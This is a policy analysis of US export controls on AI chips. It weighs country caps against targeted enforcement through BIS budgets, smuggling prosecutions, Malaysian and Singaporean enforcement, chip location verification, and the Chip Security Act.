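Experience so far gives the scarcity argument little support. Chips were already scarce in 2024 and 2025, when Anthropic complained that American AI developers could not get enough of them, yet smuggling grew. Even the B200, which was new and in great demand everywhere, was smuggled. According to Epoch AI, the Supermicro indictment dates the first diversions of B200s to April 2025, and within months the Financial Times found that the B200 was both the most sought-after and the most widely available chip on China's black market. A shortage makes a chip more valuable to an honest owner, but it also raises the price a smuggler can charge.

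No country has had a shortage imposed on it alone in this way, so none of this rules out that such a shortage would have an effect. But it would be more likely to deter a real cloud company tempted to sell some of its chips than a front company, which buys chips to divert them and has no data centre of its own to supply.

### Whether smugglers would have split their orders

The caps might also have pushed smugglers into placing many small orders. This would have been slower and more expensive, which defenders of the caps can count as a success, but critics can call it an easy way around the rule.

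The small-order limit would have allowed each company to buy about 750 B200s a year. Matching Company-1's purchases would have taken about 39 companies, each buying the maximum for two years. Smuggling the 280,000 chips that Epoch AI estimates were smuggled in 2025 would have taken about 270 companies, if half of the chips were B200s.

Registering 270 companies would have been fairly easy. At a few thousand dollars each, they might have cost about a million dollars, for a trade worth billions. Selling chips to them would have been harder. Each company needed a direct sale from an exporter, a signed certificate and an owner that BIS would not connect with the others, because the limit applied to the ultimate parent. The exporter also had to notify BIS before any shipment the size of 200 H100s. If 270 unknown companies had each ordered $40 million of chips in a year, server makers and BIS would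 have had good reason to notice.

BIS might still have missed the connection. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* pointed out that the agency would rely heavily on buyers to report how much they had already bought. A buyer that had reached its limit could have another company order for it, and the seller would usually not see the chips change hands afterwards. The paper concluded that small orders and licences within the country caps were the main gaps left for Chinese companies, though it expected them to get far fewer chips this way than before.

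The cost of splitting orders is harder to judge. Grunewald and Aird forecast in 2023 that using shell companies would reduce computing power per dollar by about 20 per cent, compared with 3 per cent for cloud companies. If so, the caps would have made smuggling noticeably more expensive, but Chinese buyers were already paying markups of 28 to 100 per cent.

The 41 purchases in the Singapore case averaged 22 servers, or about 180 chips if each server held eight. If the chips were H100s, an average purchase would have fallen just below the size that required notice to BIS. That rule did not yet apply to the buyers, so they cannot have chosen the size to avoid it. The average shows only that some alleged schemes already worked in batches that small.

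Splitting orders could also have made smugglers harder to catch. Epoch AI notes that the Malaysian broker's order was so large that it triggered a mandatory visit from Nvidia's inspectors. He had prepared for the visit, but two orders of 1,200 chips might not have triggered one.

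## Whether targeted enforcement could have worked

For eighteen months after BIS gave up on the caps in May 2025, the United States relied mostly on warnings to sellers, investigations and prosecutions to stop chip smuggling through Southeast Asia. This partial test of targeted enforcement had mixed results. Prosecutors charged the alleged organisers of the largest known scheme, but by Epoch AI's estimate the computing power smuggled into China tripled between 2024 and 2025. The test was also harsh, because BIS got no budget increase for the first eight months and lacked several tools that advocates of enforcement had asked for.

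### BIS's money and staff

BIS had a budget of $191 million when Grunewald and Fist published their recommendations in June 2025. That had to pay for writing rules and reviewing licences as well as enforcement, and AI chips are only one of many goods BIS controls. Spending on enforcement had fallen in real terms, even though BIS had taken on a wide range of new controls in 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine.

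The White House requested $313 million for BIS for the 2026 financial year. The House Appropriations Committee proposed $303 million (Export Compliance Daily, *House Funding Bill Backs Big Budget Boost for BIS*, 2025), and its Senate counterpart proposed $211 million (Export Compliance Daily, *Senate Funding Bill Has Smaller Budget Hike for BIS Than House Version*, 2025). Congress settled on $235 million (Congressional Record, 2026), and President Trump signed the increase into law on 23 January 2026 (McPherson, 2026). BIS therefore got a little over a third of the increase the White House had requested.

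The administration had meanwhile weakened BIS. In March 2025 it withheld $20 million of emergency funding that Congress had approved for the agency, more than a tenth of its budget, according to Washington Trade & Tariff Letter's *BIS Budget Cuts Draw Further Fire*. Many staff left, and a long government shutdown disrupted the agency's work. Miller & Chevalier found that BIS also took longer to process licence applications.

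Grunewald and Fist compared the $55 million enforcement budget of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) with the $140 million that smugglers had probably made from three reported cases, to show how badly BIS was outmatched. The comparison is a little unfair, because BIS may have spent more than $55 million on enforcement. The *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025) lists almost exactly that amount as the defence-related part of enforcement spending for 2024, and BIS has a second budget category.

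Investigators need to make smuggling unprofitable, which doesn't require outspending smugglers. It depends on how often they catch people and how much those people lose. One dealer on Epoch AI's list sold 4,800 chips for $230 million. The chips would have cost about $180 million, leaving a profit of roughly $50 million before expenses. Suppose a dealer who gets caught loses that profit and also pays a fine. If the authorities catch one such deal in four, a fine of $150 million would wipe out the average gain. If they catch one in twenty, the fine has to be $950 million.

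The law allows smaller-scale penalties, but a shell company with an empty bank account has little to lose from any fine. Deterrence therefore has to come from prison sentences for the people behind it and penalties for the established companies that supplied it.

Inspecting the real data centres in a suspected country would not take a large staff. Malaysia had 55 approved data centre projects in operation in November 2026. One inspector visiting one a week could see them all in just over a year, if Malaysia agreed. Counting tens of thousands of chips at a single site would take longer, and smugglers can keep servers in warehouses that aren't on any list of data centres. Even so, a dozen more inspectors in Southeast Asia would cost far less than the increase Congress turned down.

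BIS has since requested $450 million for the 2027 financial year, nearly twice what Congress had just provided, as Torres (2026) pointed out in *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)*. The money would pay for 290 more enforcement agents in the United States and 57 people to develop leads and prosecute cases, according to *BIS Looks to Significantly Expand Enforcement in FY 2027*. Agents in the United States cannot check a warehouse in Johor, but they can demand records from the American manufacturers and dealers who sold the servers.

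### Penalties, charges and delays

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has become much tougher on companies that break its rules. Its *Annual Report to Congress* puts civil and criminal penalties for 2025 at about $324 million, 18 times the previous year's total. In *FY27 BIS Budget*, his testimony to a House committee, agency head Kessler (2026) called earlier penalties "anemic". He also said that administrative penalties in 2026 had already doubled from the year before, according to Torres Trade Law.

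These totals cover every kind of export violation, so they are of little use for judging enforcement against chip smuggling. One of the largest recent settlements, for $252 million, was with Applied Materials, which makes equipment for chip factories. Unlike a company of that kind, the typical front company has no assets to lose and no lawyers to negotiate a settlement.

Criminal cases are a better measure. Since August 2025, American prosecutors have announced at least four cases over AI chips, involving ALX Solutions, Hao Global, the Janford group and the Supermicro servers. Ten people were charged in those four cases, and at least two of them have pleaded guilty, as has the company Hao Global. Singapore charged three people in a separate case in February 2025 and has added defendants since.

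The three smaller American cases involve about 3,500 H100-equivalents in total. The Singapore case adds about 15,600, if its servers held H100s and went to China, and the Supermicro case could add between 29,000 and 141,000. Together, criminal charges cover between 7 and 24 per cent of the 660,000 H100-equivalents that Epoch AI estimates smugglers brought into China through 2025. That is a respectable share for such a new and secretive trade, but most of it comes from the Supermicro case.

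How long the schemes ran before anyone faced charges matters as much as how many prosecutors caught. Four of the cases have published dates:

| Case | First alleged deals | Last dated deals | Charges or plea | Months from first deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore servers | May 2024 | February 2025 | February 2025 | 9 |
| Hao Global | October 2024 | May 2025 | October 2025 | 12 |
| Supermicro servers | About October 2023 | May 2025 | March 2026 | 29 |
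| ALX Solutions | October 2022 | July 2025 | August 2025 | 34 |

The known schemes ran for nine months to nearly three years before charges or a plea. In writing the January 2025 rule, BIS treated a year as roughly one generation of AI hardware. By that standard, the chips in the two slowest cases could have trained two generations of Chinese models before prosecutors acted. The table also makes enforcement look more effective than it is, because it omits undetected schemes.

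Singapore acted fastest, prompted by an anonymous tip. One case proves little, but it fits Grunewald and Fist's argument for paying informants. Congress already lets BIS spend part of its appropriation on awards to informants, but the agency has nothing like the large reward programme they proposed.

Enforcement against Megaspeed has been slower. When Nvidia counted the company's stock in late 2025, it found about 50,000 fewer chips than expected, and BIS put the company on the Entity List about a year later. A prompt official count could have cleared the company if the chips were in other warehouses, as Nvidia's later statement implies, or stopped later orders if they had gone to China.

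### Did smuggling fall?

Epoch AI's estimates, which show smuggling growing, stop at the end of 2025, but there are signs that the trade continued in 2026. Malaysian customs seized smuggled servers twice that year, and on 3 December Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators that smugglers were still getting computers with the company's chips into China. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reported that Huang also maintained that Nvidia had followed the rules.

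The figures for 2025 mostly measure how an underfunded agency coped when demand for smuggled chips jumped, so they don't show that targeted enforcement failed. BIS dropped the caps more than four months into the year, and the best-documented Supermicro shipments reached China in April and May. The April ban on H20s gave Chinese buyers a new reason to turn to smugglers. The extra money for enforcement arrived only in 2026, and there is no estimate for that year.

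Smuggling through Malaysia and Singapore also flourished without an official review before the sale, which might have been the most useful check. BIS stopped enforcing both the worldwide licence requirement and the caps, although it could have kept one without the other. In July 2026 Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, complained about one result (Senate Banking Committee, *Warren Invokes Power Under Statute*, 2026).

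Warren's complaint concerned a separate rule from January 2025, which required chip factories such as TSMC to presume that an advanced chip needed an export licence unless they had checked the customer. BIS wrote the rule after the Chinese company Huawei used a shell company to order what may have been millions of chips from TSMC. But the presumption had little effect once sales to most countries no longer needed a licence. Warren argued that TSMC could again be making chips for unvetted middlemen. If so, the gap had been open for more than a year, and more money for investigators would not have closed it.

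BIS also did less to help honest companies spot smugglers. CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* noted that training and outreach had slowed while penalties rose. *Mind the Gap* (Powers, November 2026) described the department as engaging less with industry. Cutting back on this help made little sense, because sellers usually see a suspicious order before any official does.

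### What Malaysia and Singapore did

Since July 2025, Malaysia has required permits for American AI chips that leave or pass through the country. Its customs officers have caught some smugglers. On 15 October 2026, they found 30 servers worth about $12.2 million, declared as electrical components, in the free trade zone at the country's main airport. Officials linked the shipment to a syndicate behind five smuggling attempts, including one in June when they seized 72 servers, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026).

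The two seizures come to 102 servers, or about 800 chips if each held eight. At the pace Epoch AI estimated for 2025, smugglers would bring that many into China in little more than a day. But a customs officer did stop the October shipment by opening the boxes. Those servers were passing through Malaysia from another Asian country, so a cap on sales to Malaysia would not have counted them unless the declared buyer was Malaysian.

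Permits work badly when the authorities do not know who has chips. On 1 December 2026 Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told parliament that the government had asked the United States for the names of companies importing advanced Nvidia chips. The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026) quotes him asking how Washington expected Malaysia to enforce the rules otherwise. Officials lacked proper records of the customers, according to CNA's *Malaysia asks US for names of firms importing advanced Nvidia chips* (2026).

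This was almost seventeen months after the permits began. Malaysia was checking chips on their way out without a list of what had come in, so a company could send its servers to China without being asked why they were missing. In November the government also said it would review past shipments with help from customs (Alhadjri and Zain, 2026, *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister*). It planned to tell all 117 approved data centre projects about the American requirements once Washington had formally explained them, according to Malaysiakini.

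The January 2025 rule required sellers to file purchase orders and buyers' certificates, which would have given BIS many of the missing names. Malaysia could have used those records only if BIS had shared them. Malaysia could also have required importers to register, or asked Nvidia and the server makers for their sales records. None of these steps requires a limit on how many chips Malaysia can buy.

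Singapore's authorities have similarly complained that American agencies gave them little help in their 2025 investigation of Megaspeed and other companies, Teoh reported. The agencies may have had a good reason, since prosecutors tend to guard evidence during a criminal inquiry, and the Justice Department was still investigating Megaspeed in November 2026. The FBI did ask Indonesia for help tracing chips, and the Indonesian police searched a Megaspeed subsidiary.

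Still, the two governments best placed to inspect the warehouses were asking Washington for information. Sharing serial numbers and buyers' names would cost little compared with a worldwide licensing system. But if a list circulates among several governments, a smuggler might learn that investigators are interested.

### Proving where a chip is

Location verification could make some of these visits unnecessary. The idea is to have a chip prove that it is close to a known place, which also proves that it is not in China. A secure version would work like this:

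1. The manufacturer builds a secret key into the chip that nobody can copy out.
2. A trusted server in a known place, such as Kuala Lumpur, sends the chip a random number.
3. The chip uses its key to sign the number and sends it back.
4. The server checks the signature and records how long the answer took.
5. The server works out the greatest distance the signal could have travelled in that time.

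Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. The signal has to go out and back, so the chip can be no further away than a signal can travel in half the response time. If a valid answer reaches Kuala Lumpur in 4 milliseconds, the chip is within 400 kilometres. Shenzhen is about 2,500 kilometres away, so an answer from there would take at least 25 milliseconds. Even at the speed of light in a vacuum, it would take about 17.

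A smuggler can delay a signal but cannot speed it up, so a fast answer is strong evidence that the chip is nearby. A slow answer may mean only that the network was busy, so the server can repeat the test many times and keep the fastest result.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, estimates that such checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That distance corresponds to a delay of a third of a millisecond. This accuracy is easily enough to distinguish Malaysia from Shenzhen, but in northern Vietnam, a 20-mile error could put a chip on either side of the Chinese border. The check also cannot establish whether a server is in its data centre or in a freight warehouse across town, ready to be flown out.

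It also does not show who is using the chip, so it cannot detect remote access by a Chinese company. And a smuggler can disconnect the chip. A chip that stops responding has not necessarily been smuggled, because honest owners switch machines off and some keep them on closed networks. But if thousands of chips stopped responding at once, inspectors would know which sites to inspect.

Location checks could have been especially useful against the dummy servers in the Supermicro indictment. A dummy may look convincing to a visitor, but it has no genuine chip to sign the reply to a location check.

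Nvidia has begun to require something like this. On 30 November 2026 it announced that specialist AI cloud companies (neoclouds) outside the United States would have to run its free Fleet Intelligence software, according to Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026). The software estimates the servers' locations from response times and other data they send (EconoTimes, *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*, 2026). Nvidia is also appointing a compliance chief who will report to Huang and the board, according to Stanciuc's *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (2026).

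The software covers a little over 100,000 chips so far, while Megaspeed alone had imported at least 136,000. Nvidia has not given a start date for the requirement, which might not apply to a trading firm that never claims to be a cloud company. The software also will not report chips that are already in China.

### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon require such checks. Lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. It would require the Commerce Department to make companies either track the location of the advanced AI chips they export or monitor inventories of them, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026).

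The industry has given mixed messages about whether this is practical. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that they could do it. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays his account from MIT Technology Review and adds that Nvidia put nothing in writing. Nvidia now requires its own tool for some customers, so the claim that tracking is infeasible has become hard to defend, at least for ordinary data centres.

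On 3 December 2026 Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Banking Committee, agreed to attach the act and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill. He had not previously signalled support for them, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal reported that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed and that Congress has passed a defence bill every year for over 50 years. The act is therefore likely to become law, but it had not done so as of 4 December.

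The bill's effect will depend largely on how the Commerce Department applies it. As drafted, it would allow facility inspections, statements from companies, or signals from the chips themselves. Written statements would add little, because smugglers already fake leases and invent customers, and inspections need staff. Signals from the chips would be the hardest for a front company to fake. They would also apply to honest owners in every country, but would not limit what those owners could buy.

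### Tracking shipments and counting servers

In *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline*, Harithas proposed tracking chips from the first sale. BIS would certify distributors, who would have to use approved freight companies named in the paperwork at the point of sale. Digital shipping documents would be harder to forge than paper ones. If a shipment did not arrive within a set time, the freight company would have to tell BIS, which could then make a spot check.

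This could catch a smuggler who redirects a crate on its way to the buyer. It would have done much less against the alleged Supermicro scheme, in which the servers reached the declared buyer before they were repacked for China. Certification would not obviously have helped either, since the people prosecutors accuse include a co-founder and a manager at the manufacturer itself.

Harithas also proposed regional units where BIS staff would work with officers on loan from local customs agencies. That proposal looks better now than when he made it, because an officer in such a unit could have compared Malaysia's export permits with American sales records, and Malaysia is asking for roughly that comparison.

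Sellers can also count their customers' servers after delivery. Nvidia's audit of Megaspeed found a discrepancy that no government had made public, so audits can work even when the customer looks like a legitimate cloud company. But they depend on a reliable auditor, and in the Supermicro case one defendant allegedly arranged for a friendly auditor. Checking serial numbers, making surprise visits and requiring cryptographically signed responses from the chips would make audits harder to manipulate.

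Sellers have also begun to use their market power to track buyers. Cloud companies in Southeast Asia must join a monitoring programme to qualify as official Nvidia partners, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. Real cloud companies want that status, but a front company can avoid the monitoring if another seller will supply it with servers.

### Finding smugglers in time

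Supporters of targeted enforcement can point out that investigators found the biggest alleged schemes despite having little money and poor tools. Supermicro's compliance staff noticed something wrong with Company-1's orders, and Nvidia's inspectors noticed the gap at Megaspeed. Officials might have stopped some of the later shipments if the companies had been required to report these warning signs to BIS immediately and someone at BIS had been available to investigate.

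Defenders of the caps can use the same cases to argue that prosecution comes too late. Company-1 bought $2.5 billion of servers before prosecutors charged anyone, and a guilty plea in 2026 does not bring back servers that reached China in 2025. A limit on sales would have applied from the first order, even if no one suspected smuggling.

Politicians of both parties are now closer to the second view of what went wrong, but they have not revived the caps. At the December hearing, Warren asked why the government had let Nvidia put national security at risk, and Scott promised to find out who knew what and when (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

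The delays are the most serious problem with targeted enforcement as the United States has practised it. Fixing them seems to depend more on getting information to officials sooner than on restricting whole countries. Requiring licences for suspected countries lets officials review orders before the chips leave, and with location checks they would learn within days if a server stopped responding. Neither was in place for ordinary sales to Malaysia or Thailand while the largest known schemes were running. It is too early to judge whether they will work there now, and Bureaucracy Times noted that BIS has not explained how it will measure success.

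A cap would have needed many of the same inspectors as targeted enforcement. Its advantage is that once a country reached its total, officials in Washington could have refused further orders without an inspection. Until then, BIS would have had to check whether each large buyer was genuine, whether several small buyers were secretly the same company, and whether validated data centres still had their chips. It would have had to do this for about 120 countries on a budget of $191 million, leaving less time for the few countries where investigators had reason to suspect smuggling.
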